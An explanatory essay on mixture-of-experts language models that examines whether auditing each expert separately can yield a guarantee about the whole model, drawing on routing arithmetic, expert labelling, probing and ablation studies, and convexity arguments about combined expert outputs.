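# Whether audits of individual experts add up to a guarantee about a whole mixture-of-experts model

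## What does it mean to audit a model expert by expert?

A mixture-of-experts language model divides much of its computation among many small neural networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a network computes) while using a small fraction of them at each step. This has become the usual way to build large models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) notes that all ten of the top-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were mixtures of experts. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is also a mixture of experts, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

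An auditor could check a mixture-of-experts model by inspecting its experts one at a time, clearing each of them, and concluding that the whole model is clear as well. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "clear" means for a single expert and on what the rest of the model does with the experts' outputs.

### From text to the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The running example is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which means anyone can download its parameters. It has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). An embedding table turns each input token into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and 48 layers then revise that vector. Researchers call the changing vector at each token position the residual stream, or the state.

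Each layer of a standard model has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention takes information from the states at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current state. It is the only part that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network then processes the state at each position separately and adds the result to that state. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

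Each attention layer and feed-forward network adds to the state without overwriting it, so the final state is the starting vector plus all of their additions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls this additive structure the key property behind methods that credit a model's output to its components. These additions are not independent, though, because each component computes its own from a state that already contains the earlier ones.

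### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In a mixture-of-experts model, a set of experts and a router take the place of the single feed-forward network. The layer computes

h′ = h + S(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here h is the state after attention, x is a rescaled copy of it, and h′ is the new state. S is a shared expert, which runs on every token. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the k experts the router selects. Qwen3-30B-A3B has no shared expert, so its equation has no S(x) term.

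Take the last "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room", a sentence that Herbst and colleagues use as a test case. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the following happens at that position:

1. The layer rescales the state to a standard size, a step known as normalisation. Attention compares the rescaled state with those at earlier positions, gathers information from them (including, presumably, that "elephant in" came just before) and adds the result to the state.
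2. The layer rescales the new state, which gives x. The router multiplies x with 128 learned vectors, one for each expert, and so obtains 128 scores.
3. Top-k routing keeps the eight highest scores. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns them into eight positive weights that sum to one.
4. The eight selected experts run in parallel on the same x. Each uses two matrices to produce two lists of 768 numbers, passes one list through a smooth threshold function, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to map the product back to 2,048 numbers.
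5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds all eight to the state.

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) describe the routing arithmetic this way in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*. The sizes come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). The other 120 experts in the layer contribute nothing to this token.

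The weights are relative. Suppose that a layer selects just two experts, with scores of 2 and 1. Their weights come to about 0.73 and 0.27. If the lower score rises to 2, both experts get 0.5, although nothing about the higher-scoring expert has changed. (Some implementations apply the softmax to all the experts before selecting, and some of those do not rescale afterwards, so the details vary from model to model.)

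Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, for a total of 6,144 (Su, Li and colleagues, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, 2025). Expert 12 in one layer and expert 12 in the next are unrelated networks. A later model in the same family, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, differs in ways that matter to an auditor. The comparison below draws on Qwen's model card, *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) and Tian, Xu and Li's *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026).

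| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 40 |
| Numbers in the state | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per layer | 128 | 256 |
| Routed experts selected per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts per layer | none | 1 |
| Experts in all | 6,144 | 10,280 |
| Parameters, total and active per token | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion | 35 billion, about 3 billion |
| Layers with attention | 48 | 10 |

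In the other 30 layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recurrent component called Gated DeltaNet replaces attention and carries information forward from token to token. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes the same layout in Qwen3.5, with three recurrent layers before each attention layer. Designers include a shared expert mainly because it improves performance. Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments in which models without a shared expert tended to do worse than models with one, while a second or third added little. Qwen's designers have gone back and forth on including them. Qwen2.5's mixture-of-experts models had shared experts, and Qwen3's do not.

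On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released a newer model than either of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Qwen3-30B-A3B is still the better example because researchers have studied its internals so often, including Herbst, Su, Tian and Ye and their colleagues, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*.

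### Three things that people call an audit

A per-expert audit produces a claim about one expert. The claim can be a description, a test result or a theorem, and these differ a good deal in what an auditor can conclude from them.

Herbst and colleagues automatically generate descriptions of what each expert does. For each expert, they collect the 20 text passages in which it makes its largest contribution to the state, measured as the length of Eᵢ(x) times the weight gᵢ. They use the weighted output rather than selection alone because a selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. A language model then receives the passages, along with the three tokens that the expert most promotes where its contribution peaks, and writes a one-sentence label. According to its label, one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian administrative geography, the sequence of province,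 county and district.

A sample test checks a claim against particular inputs. To test their labels, Herbst and colleagues gave a second language model ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts in the same layer were active, then asked it which passages fitted the label. They also ran a more demanding test on another model, OLMoE-1B-7B, using new sentences written from the label alone. In the elephant sentence, the expert under test should activate at "the" and make the model more likely to predict "room".

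A proof over a set of inputs shows that an expert has some property for every vector in the set, including vectors nobody has tried. For example, we can prove a limit on the length of the output of any expert of the kind described above. The threshold function never increases the size of a number, so the length of E(x) is at most a·b·c·r², where r is the length of x and a, b and c are the largest factors by which the expert's three matrices can stretch a vector. Anyone can compute those factors from the weights, and normalisation keeps r below a known limit, so the bound covers every input the expert could receive. The result is weak because it limits how far the expert can push the state, but not in which direction.

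Only the proof is a guarantee, while descriptions and sample tests are evidence that gets stronger as more are added. If 20 random draws produce no failures, the failure rate could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 draws without a failure, that upper limit falls to about one in a thousand. Sampling cannot bring it to zero without testing every possible input, and Qwen3's vocabulary allows more than 10⁵¹ different ten-token prompts. Random draws also reflect ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for the rare inputs that cause failures.

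Ye and colleagues make both kinds of claim about the router. The router's scores are a linear function of the state, so the researchers could split the state into a part that affects the scores and a remainder that contributes exactly zero to all of them. They call it "not a statistical claim, but a mathematical guarantee" that the remainder cannot change the selection at that layer. They also trained small classifiers to predict the top-scoring expert from the part that affects the scores, and these were right about 99% of the time on sampled text. This result is strong evidence about that text. The classifiers could be less accurate on other kinds of text, whereas the remainder contributes zero to the scores on any text.

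### The hoped-for inference

A whole-model guarantee is a claim that the complete model has a stated property on every input in a stated set. The hope behind expert-by-expert auditing is to derive one as follows:

> For every expert E in the model, and every vector x that can reach E, the output E(x) has property P. Therefore, for every prompt in the set D, the model's output has property Q.

The inference "every expert passes, therefore the model passes" has a gap, because "passes" refers to P for the experts and to Q for the model. P is a property of vectors, while Q is usually a property of text, such as never containing instructions for making a nerve agent, and no expert outputs text. An auditor has to find conditions on vectors that can be checked expert by expert, and then show that those conditions, together with facts about how the model connects its experts, imply Q. Without this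 last step, called composition, the audit produces 6,144 separate findings about experts but doesn't establish Q.

The claim covers only "every vector x that can reach E", meaning every input that the rest of the model can deliver to the expert. If an auditor required P for all vectors, an expert might fail on ones that never occur in the running model. But this restriction means that the auditor must know something about the rest of the model to finish auditing even one expert.

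The kind of audit also limits the conclusion. If the audits test P only on samples, then even a flawless composition step gives evidence about the model, but not a guarantee.

Auditing a model expert by expert is appealing largely because there are few enough experts to check them all. Herbst and colleagues labelled all 384 experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the whole model has only 16 times as many, so a team with a moderate budget could examine every one. Auditing the individual numbers inside the experts, which researchers call neurons, would mean checking about 4.7 million items. Auditing combinations of experts would take far more work, since the router can choose among more than a trillion sets of eight at each layer.

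The architecture also makes the idea seem plausible. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so none of them takes another's output as its input, and their weighted outputs are added together. Herbst and colleagues suggest that their findings may reduce the cost of auditing large models. Other researchers doubt that the expert is the right unit. Zhou and colleagues find that single experts serve several domains, and Ye and colleagues would rather interpret the sequence of experts that a token passes through. Herbst and colleagues do not endorse inferring a guarantee about the whole model from audits of its experts. They warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts, and they recommend "not using interpretability alone as a safety guarantee".

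### What an expert-only audit leaves out

Even a perfect audit of all 6,144 experts would not examine these parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

- The router in each layer determines which experts run and with what weights. Someone who altered only the routers would leave every finding about the experts' own functions true and still have a different model.
- Attention determines what information from earlier in the text is present in the state when an expert runs. Each layer has 32 attention heads that do this in different ways.
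- Normalisation rescales the whole state before each part of a layer and again before the output. How much an expert's contribution counts therefore depends on the size of everything else in the state. When Herbst and colleagues credit experts with a share of the final scores, they have to replace the last normalisation with a linear approximation.
- The embedding table fixes the vector from which each position starts.
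- The output layer determines which tokens a given direction in the final state favours. A finding about an expert's output vector becomes a finding about words only by way of this layer.

An audit of every expert would cover 95% of the model's parameters but only about 55% of those active for any given token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 768 numbers, or about 4.7 million parameters, and the experts together hold about 29 billion of the model's 30.5 billion. The routers hold about 13 million, less than 0.05% of the total. Each token uses only eight experts per layer. Across all layers, those experts hold 1.8 billion of the 3.3 billion parameters active for that token.

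## How much can an audit establish about a single expert?

To clear a model expert by expert, an auditor must be able to make reliable claims about one expert, and for some experts this looks easy. OLMoE-1B-7B is an open model with 16 layers of 64 experts each. Expert 17 in its last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, the markup language that mathematicians use for formulas. Herbst and colleagues generated a label for this expert, and in their test of the label, all 20 passages were sorted correctly.

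They also measured how narrow the expert is without relying on labels. They grouped the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of related tokens, counted how often the expert promotes tokens from each cluster, and compared the result with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the expert promotes the same mix as the layer, and 1 means no overlap. Expert 17 scored 0.35. It scored only 0.07 when the same measure was applied to the tokens it receives, so it takes in nearly every kind of token but promotes very few kinds. An expert in the previous layer that completes role-playing game jargon scored 0.42.

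Herbst and colleagues conclude from cases like these that experts perform small tasks rather than cover broad subjects such as biology. That would help an auditor, because a small task is easier to describe and check than a subject.

### Clean neurons exist, but how many?

Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. An expert full of polysemantic neurons would be hard to sum up in a sentence. So Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons in experts are closer to monosemantic (one concept each) than neurons in dense models, which have a single feed-forward network per layer.

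Their method, k-sparse probing, starts with a concept, such as "this token is part of a numerator", and 5,000 tokens, half of which fit it. The researchers find the k neurons whose average activation differs most between the two halves, then train a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They measure its accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens it labels as fitting the concept that actually do) and recall (the share of fitting tokens it finds). If a classifier using one neuron scores as well as one using 64, that neuron tracks the concept by itself.

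They ran these probes on six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, using 58 concepts drawn from grammar, LaTeX, programming and surface features such as capital letters. A single neuron was often nearly enough in the mixtures, but single neurons did much worse in the dense models, where scores recovered only as k grew. OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense relative with about the same total parameters but seven times as many active per token. The mixtures with the sparsest routing had the cleanest neurons. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of its eight experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128.

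For each concept, though, the researchers searched every expert in every layer and reported the best one. This shows that clean neurons exist somewhere in the model, but not whether *every* expert is clean, which is what an auditor needs to know.

The search also favours the mixtures, because it takes the best of 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B but the best of only 36 networks in the dense Qwen3-4B. The probes test each expert only on tokens that the router sends to it. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000, and a quarter of those, fewer than 80, would be held back for testing. The highest of 6,144 scores on such small samples will tend to be too high, and Herbst and colleagues describe no further set of tokens for confirming the top expert's score.

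Filtering by route can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert fit the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 of 0.95. These problems don't overturn the finding, but the real difference between mixtures and dense models may be smaller than the difference in their scores. The concepts are also easy to label with a script or a grammar tagger, and none of them is much like deception or knowledge of toxins, which a safety audit would look for.

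### Why more experts should mean less overlap

The six mixtures differ in their training data, the size of their experts and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of routing. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used toy models to get a cleaner comparison in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero, with each number standing for one concept, or feature. Each network had to compress the list and then rebuild it. The dense network compressed it into 20 dimensions, while the mixtures divided the same 20 dimensions among four, ten or 20 experts.

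The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and the mixtures packed fewer as their number of experts grew. Features that go to different experts cannot interfere with each other, so each feature shares space only with the others in its own expert. The dense network rebuilt its inputs more accurately, which is the benefit of superposition. All three mixtures activated about the same share of their experts at once, so this experiment supports having more and smaller experts, which is slightly different from sparser routing. In even smaller networks that ran one expert at a time, adding experts made the routing sparser, and the features also became cleaner.

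Even when superposition is reduced, much of it can remain. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks of ten experts each and counted the features that each expert represented cleanly. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no clean feature, 387 had one, and only 14 had three or more. When they gave each expert its own group of features at the start of training, 335 still had none.

A clean feature was also not exclusive to its expert. Experts with one clean feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, and 67% of those in which that feature was the only active one. When the feature appeared with others, they handled 18%, and the router sent the rest to other experts. An auditor who had found and cleared the expert for a concept would have missed most of the inputs in which the concept appeared.

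Chaudhari and colleagues also show how to eliminate superposition in these toy models. If at most *a* features are active together, a designer can build one expert for each possible set of *a* features, so that each expert has room for every feature it receives. With 100 features and five active at a time, that takes about 75 million experts. The researchers say it is uncertain whether their findings carry over to real models. Their account of which features belong to which expert assumes only one expert runs at a time, and may fail when several do.

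### What a label leaves out

Unlike the probes, the labels cover every expert in the layers that Herbst and colleagues chose: eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. A judge that accepted all 20 passages would get 0.67, and one that misjudged one of the ten positive passages and one of the ten negative ones would get 0.9. These scores are the best evidence that most experts in a layer, not only the most striking ones, do something that a sentence can roughly describe.

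But the labels describe experts at their most active. The researchers ran each model on two million tokens, cut into 62,500 short passages, and for each expert kept the 40 passages in which it made its largest contributions. Both the label and the positive test passages came from these 40. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process about 125,000 of the two million tokens, so nearly everything it did went unexamined. A behaviour that adds little to the state would not appear in the 40 passages, and one that occurs once in ten million tokens would probably not appear in the sample at all.

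Herbst and colleagues examined five labels that failed. One OLMoE expert predicts verbs after words such as "can" and "to". Some of its 20 passages contained words like "defeat" and "prevail", and the labelling model produced a label about verbs of achievement. The judge rejected nine of the ten genuine passages because they contained ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the F1 was 0.18. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B that is active in explanations of all kinds got a label about philosophy, law and logic, apparently because its passages mentioned Socrates and Murphy's law. The test caught these errors because it included passages that the labels didn't fit. If such passages had been rare, all ten might have fitted the label, and the test would have missed the error.

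A label can also score well and still be misleading. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE describes names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and has an F1 of 0.88. The researchers examined the expert by hand and found that it responds to fragments of words, such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and promotes other fragments that look similar. The label scored well because such fragments are common in transliterated names. The expert also activates on a legal notice about GuruFocus.com, a website for investors. An auditor who trusted the label would be wrong about which inputs activate the expert, and might worry about how the model treats certain nationalities.

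Herbst and colleagues say that expert labels are tentative summaries that researchers should check by removing experts and trying unfamiliar inputs. They accept that some superposition probably remains within experts, and possibly between them. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that single experts are polysemantic, but the paths through them are not.

### Testing a label on new sentences

The elephant sentence comes from the trigger-target test, which checks whether an expert's label predicts what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 sentences containing a trigger word (such as "the") and a target word (such as "room"), and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. They then ranked all 64 experts in that expert's layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's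 score.

In most cases the expert under test ranked first or among the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not select it on control sentences written for other experts in the same layer. Herbst and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the expert is a valid unit of analysis.

Both numbers need to be compared with a baseline. OLMoE selects eight experts for each token and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert that raises the target word at all is in the top eight. A router that selected eight of 64 experts at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, which is more than the 80% on control sentences. (When a trigger word splits into several tokens, an expert can be selected at any of them, which may explain part of the difference.) The 80% figure alone therefore shows no selectivity. The contrast with the matched sentences, on which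 the router consistently selected the expert, is good evidence of it.

That contrast supports the modest claim that the expert tends to activate where its label predicts and to push towards the predicted word. Because the test sentences come from the label, the test can't show what else the expert does. In this test, the researchers calculated each expert's direct contribution rather than removing experts, which leaves out any effect an expert has by changing the input to later layers.

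### What the model loses without an expert

Ablation, which means removing a component or setting it to zero, tests more directly what an expert is for. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, turned it into a measure of specialisation for image classifiers. They zeroed one expert at a time and recorded the fraction of its accuracy that the model lost on each of 1,000 classes of image. A perfect specialist would cost the model all of its accuracy on one class and none on the rest. The polysemanticity of an expert is the distance between its actual list of losses and that ideal:

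p = ‖d − e‖

Here d is the list of losses, and e has a 1 for the class with the largest loss and 0 everywhere else. If removing an expert cuts accuracy to zero on one class and by half on another, p is 0.5.

The average fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. In a model with 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. With hundreds of experts, many served a single class or a group of similar ones. The average leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing, but an auditor can't ignore them. Such an expert may be idle on the test images but active on others, or it may duplicate another expert's work. Oldfield and colleagues note that their measure describes behaviour on the test set, not on unfamiliar data.

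### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If more experts means cleaner experts, a designer could try to have an enormous number of them. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so Monet assembles them from parts. Each layer has 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and every pairing of a bottom with a top counts as an expert. Expert (i, j) computes

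Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The bottom half, Uᵢ and bᵢ, turns the input into a short list of numbers (16 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model). The function σ sets the negative numbers to zero and squares the rest. The top half, Vⱼ and cⱼ, maps the list back to a full-sized vector. A second version of Monet splits its experts into left and right halves and performs slightly better. At 1.4 billion parameters, it averaged 0.478 on eight benchmarks, while a dense model of similar size with the same training averaged 0.484.

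Some of the experts look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in names like "Bay Area", and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". But Park and colleagues don't report how many experts are this specific, and one they list under biology activates on "tortoiseshell", "tortured souls" and "tortilla".

The main evidence for Monet comes from removing many experts at once. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if its routing score for that subject was at least twice its score for any other. About a third of Monet's experts belonged to one of 14 academic subjects, and the rest were generalists. In OLMoE, no expert met the rule for any subject, which fits the view that ordinary experts specialise in tasks.

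Removing the chemistry experts lowered accuracy on chemistry questions from 29.6% to 24.1%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. It also lowered biology accuracy by 2.4 points. Removing the biology experts lowered biology accuracy from 40.5% to 35.8%, so the model kept most of its advantage over guessing. Removing about 47,000 law experts lowered the law score by less than a point. Accuracy in the other subjects changed by at most half a point on average.

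The effects were larger for a version of Monet trained on code. The scores below are the percentages of programming problems the model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Experts removed | Share of all experts | Score in that language | Average change in the other five | Largest drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6 → 1.1 | −1.1 | Lua, −2.9 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4 → 12.2 | −1.8 | Python, −3.5 |
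| Java | 5.2% | 28.7 → 8.4 | −1.8 | Python, −5.3 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4 → 21.3 | −1.4 | PHP, −3.1 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0 → 1.2 | −0.6 | PHP, −2.5 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2 → 1.6 | −1.1 | Python, −3.0 |

The model depended heavily on the experts that the rule identified for Python, Lua and PHP. The rule identified three times as many experts for JavaScript, yet the model kept more than two-thirds of its ability when they were removed. The damage was also less even than the averages suggest. For example, removing the Java experts lowered the model's Python score by a sixth.

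The experiment on toxic language is the closest of these to a safety audit. Park and colleagues flagged experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text, and removed them. Before the removal, the model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 92.6% of the toxic prompts in a standard test. Removing 4.1% of the experts brought this down to 76.8% and left average benchmark performance unchanged. Removing 14.4%, including all those over the strictest threshold, brought it down only to 56.4%, and performance slipped from 0.478 to 0.467. The flagged experts also included one that responds to words for diseases, often in claims about preventing or curing them. Park and colleagues call their selection rules "basic and minimal", and more refined rules might do better.

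### Experts that share weights

Monet builds the 262,144 experts in each layer from only 1,024 stored halves, so an auditor can't treat them as separate items. Each half belongs to 512 experts, and each expert shares a half with 1,022 others. In the version that splits experts into bottom and top halves, all 512 experts with the same bottom compute the same 16 numbers from a given input and differ only in what they do with them. If those numbers don't distinguish two concepts, none of the 512 experts can. Clearing 100,000 experts would therefore provide much weaker evidence than 100,000 independent results. A later change to one half would also make 512 audits out of date.

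Removing an expert from Monet also leaves its weights in place, because it only sets the routing weight of one pair to zero, and both halves remain in use in other pairs. This may be one reason some abilities survived the removals. The experts in Oldfield and colleagues' image classifiers share weights too, since each expert's matrix is a different weighted sum of the same simple matrices.

Shared weights reduce the computation some proofs need. Let tᵢ and sⱼ be the largest factors by which Uᵢ and Vⱼ can stretch a vector, and let r be the greatest length of an input vector. The output of expert (i, j) is never longer than sⱼ(tᵢr + ‖bᵢ‖)² + ‖cⱼ‖. An auditor could measure the 1,024 halves to limit the output length of all 262,144 experts in the layer, though these limits would be as weak as those for ordinary experts.

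Experts also share routing. Monet computes one set of routing weights for every four layers, so the "tortilla" expert is four networks, one in each layer, that switch on together. Within a layer, the router chooses bottoms and tops separately and runs every combination. If it picks bottoms 3 and 8 and tops 5 and 9 to run experts (3, 5) and (8, 9), it also runs (3, 9) and (8, 5).

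## What changes when several experts act on the same token?

Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight experts on a token and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. An auditor who has cleared all eight experts still has to show that this sum is acceptable. For some properties, one line of algebra proves it, but for others the sum can be unacceptable even when every expert passes.

### Limits that survive averaging

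Suppose that researchers have linked one direction in the state to deceptive text, and that an auditor has proved a limit for every expert: its output never reads more than 0.9 along that direction. The reading is a dot product, d · E(x), where d is a vector of length 1. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the eight weights are positive and sum to one, so the reading of the combined output is

d · Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) = Σ gᵢ (d · Eᵢ(x)) ≤ 0.9 × Σ gᵢ = 0.9

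The mixture stays within the same limit as the individual experts. This holds whichever eight experts the router selects and however it weights them, so 128 audits per layer cover more than a trillion possible sets of eight.

The same reasoning works for any convex set. A set of vectors is convex if the straight line between any two members stays inside it, so a weighted average of members is always inside it too. Limits on a vector's reading in one direction or on its length define convex sets, as does any combination of such limits. If a set isn't convex, some weighted average of two members falls outside it. An auditor could then guarantee that the mixture stays inside the set only by knowing which outputs and weights actually occur together.

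The argument also depends on the weights summing to one. In models that don't rescale them after selection, such as Qwen1.5-MoE, they sum to less than one, as Li, Ma and colleagues note in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Smaller weights pull the mixture towards zero, so it still meets an upper limit of 0.9 but can fall below a lower limit. For example, if two experts both give readings of 0.6, they pass a minimum of 0.5, but with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 their mixture gives a reading of only 0.3.

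These limits apply to what one layer adds, not to the state itself, which already holds the additions of earlier layers.

### Shared experts and rescaled weights

The layer adds a shared expert's output in full instead of including it in the average. Suppose the auditor wants the layer's total reading to be at most 1.0, and every expert passes at 0.9. The routed experts' combined reading is at most 0.9, but the shared expert can add another 0.9, for a total of 1.8.

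Several recent models loosen the bound further by multiplying the routed mixture by a constant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash normalizes the weights of its six selected experts to sum to one, then multiplies them by 1.5, according to NVIDIA's software documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a factor of 2.5, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial transcription of both models' settings. Step-3.5-Flash uses a factor of 3, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. The rule in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) makes the weights of four routed experts sum to four, while the shared expert keeps a weight of one.

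| Model or rule | Routed weights sum to | Highest total reading if every expert reads at most 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no shared expert | 1 | 0.9 |
| Plain average plus one shared expert | 1 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if it also normalises first | 2.5 | 3.15 |
| Step-3.5-Flash, routed experts only | 3 | 2.7 |
| Olmo-core rule | 4 | 4.5 |

Designers rescale the routed experts' combined output because averaging makes it too small. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) says the routed experts would otherwise be neglected during training, and uses simulation to find a factor of about 2 for four routed experts and one shared expert. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) derives its factor by assuming that all experts' outputs start out equally long and at right angles to each other. Four such outputs of length 1, with equal weights, have an average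 of length ½, so doubling it matches the length of the shared expert's output. But if all four point the same way, their average has length 1, and doubling makes it 2. The factor suits typical outputs at the start of training, but an auditor has to allow for the worst case in the finished model.

An auditor who knows the factor can allow for it by setting a stricter limit for each expert. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a limit of 0.4 is enough, since 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. The auditor has to take the factor and the number of shared experts from the model's design, because an audit of one expert doesn't reveal either.

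Kimi K3 needs a different treatment because it normalises the combined output of its routed experts. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts and averages their outputs. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the layer then normalises the average, projects it to full size and adds the outputs of two shared experts. Normalising a vector of 3,584 numbers in the usual way gives it a length of about 60, apart from some learned rescaling. Sixteen experts that each pass a length limit of 0.9 can therefore produce a routed vector of length 60, and tightening the limit to 0.09 would hardly change that. But the normalisation also caps the length of the routed part, so the auditor gets a limit without examining any routed expert.

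In all these designs, if no expert ever has a positive reading along the monitored direction, then no sum or positive rescaling of their outputs has one either, though in Kimi K3 the auditor would have to take the reading after the projection. Requiring this of every expert is a very demanding test, since an expert fails if its reading is 0.001 on a single reachable input.

### Rules that averaging breaks

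Some sensible rules aren't convex. An auditor might require a signal to be decisive in either direction, with an absolute value of at least 0.5. If one expert outputs +1 and another outputs −1, both pass. With equal weights, their mixture is 0, which fails even though both audits are correct and no shared expert or rescaling is involved.

A mixture can also break a rule against combinations that each expert obeys. Suppose one reading tracks a dangerous ingredient, another tracks the method for using it, and an output passes unless both readings exceed 0.4. One expert outputs (1, 0) and another outputs (0, 1), so both pass. Their equal mixture is (0.5, 0.5), which fails.

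The most natural rule for a language model is that it should never choose a forbidden word, and this rule has the same problem. In one simplified model, the layer's output alone determines the scores of three words.

| | "Yes" | "No" | Forbidden word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal mixture | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A mixture of two experts can rank a forbidden word first even when neither expert does. An auditor can avoid this by testing a stricter, convex rule, such as requiring every expert to score the forbidden word at least one point below a particular word like "sorry". Any weighted average of the experts' scores then keeps that gap. But such a rule will reject many harmless experts, because ordinary experts don't generally score "sorry" above other words.

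### Removing experts and measuring the damage

These failures show what mixing can do, but not how experts in trained models depend on each other. Ablation experiments give some evidence on that. Much work on pruning, which means deleting experts to save memory, assumes that simple statistics reveal which experts matter. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this assumption on OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics recorded for each expert were how often the router selects it, its average routing weight when selected, the size of its activations and how much those vary.

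The researchers tested four statistics at five layers in three models, for 60 combinations in total. For each combination, they took 200 token positions and ranked the routed experts active at each position by the statistic. They zeroed the highest-ranked expert and measured the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked expert. If a statistic were useful, zeroing the highest-ranked expert would reliably raise the loss more. None of the 60 combinations passed both significance tests after correction for multiple comparisons, and every effect was smaller than 0.23 standard deviations.

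As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by their routing weight on the token being tested. This produced one significant effect, of 0.231, in the last layer of OLMoE, and they argue that the experiment therefore had enough power to detect a real effect. But they rejected an effect of nearly the same size, 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE, because a second test, the Wilcoxon test, didn't confirm it. That test doesn't confirm the control effect either, because its p-value of 0.019 is above the corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 positions, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. The results rule out a strong relationship between these statistics and an expert's effect on individual tokens, but not a weak one. They still give an auditor with a small budget no basis for skipping experts that the router seldom selects.

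In a second experiment on OLMoE, the researchers removed the eight active experts at one layer in order of routing weight, highest first, until only one was left. They used 500 token positions per condition. The table shows the rise in loss at three of the six layers they tested, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | Average, one expert removed | Average, seven removed | Exceeded on 5% of tokens, seven removed |
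|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 0.709 |
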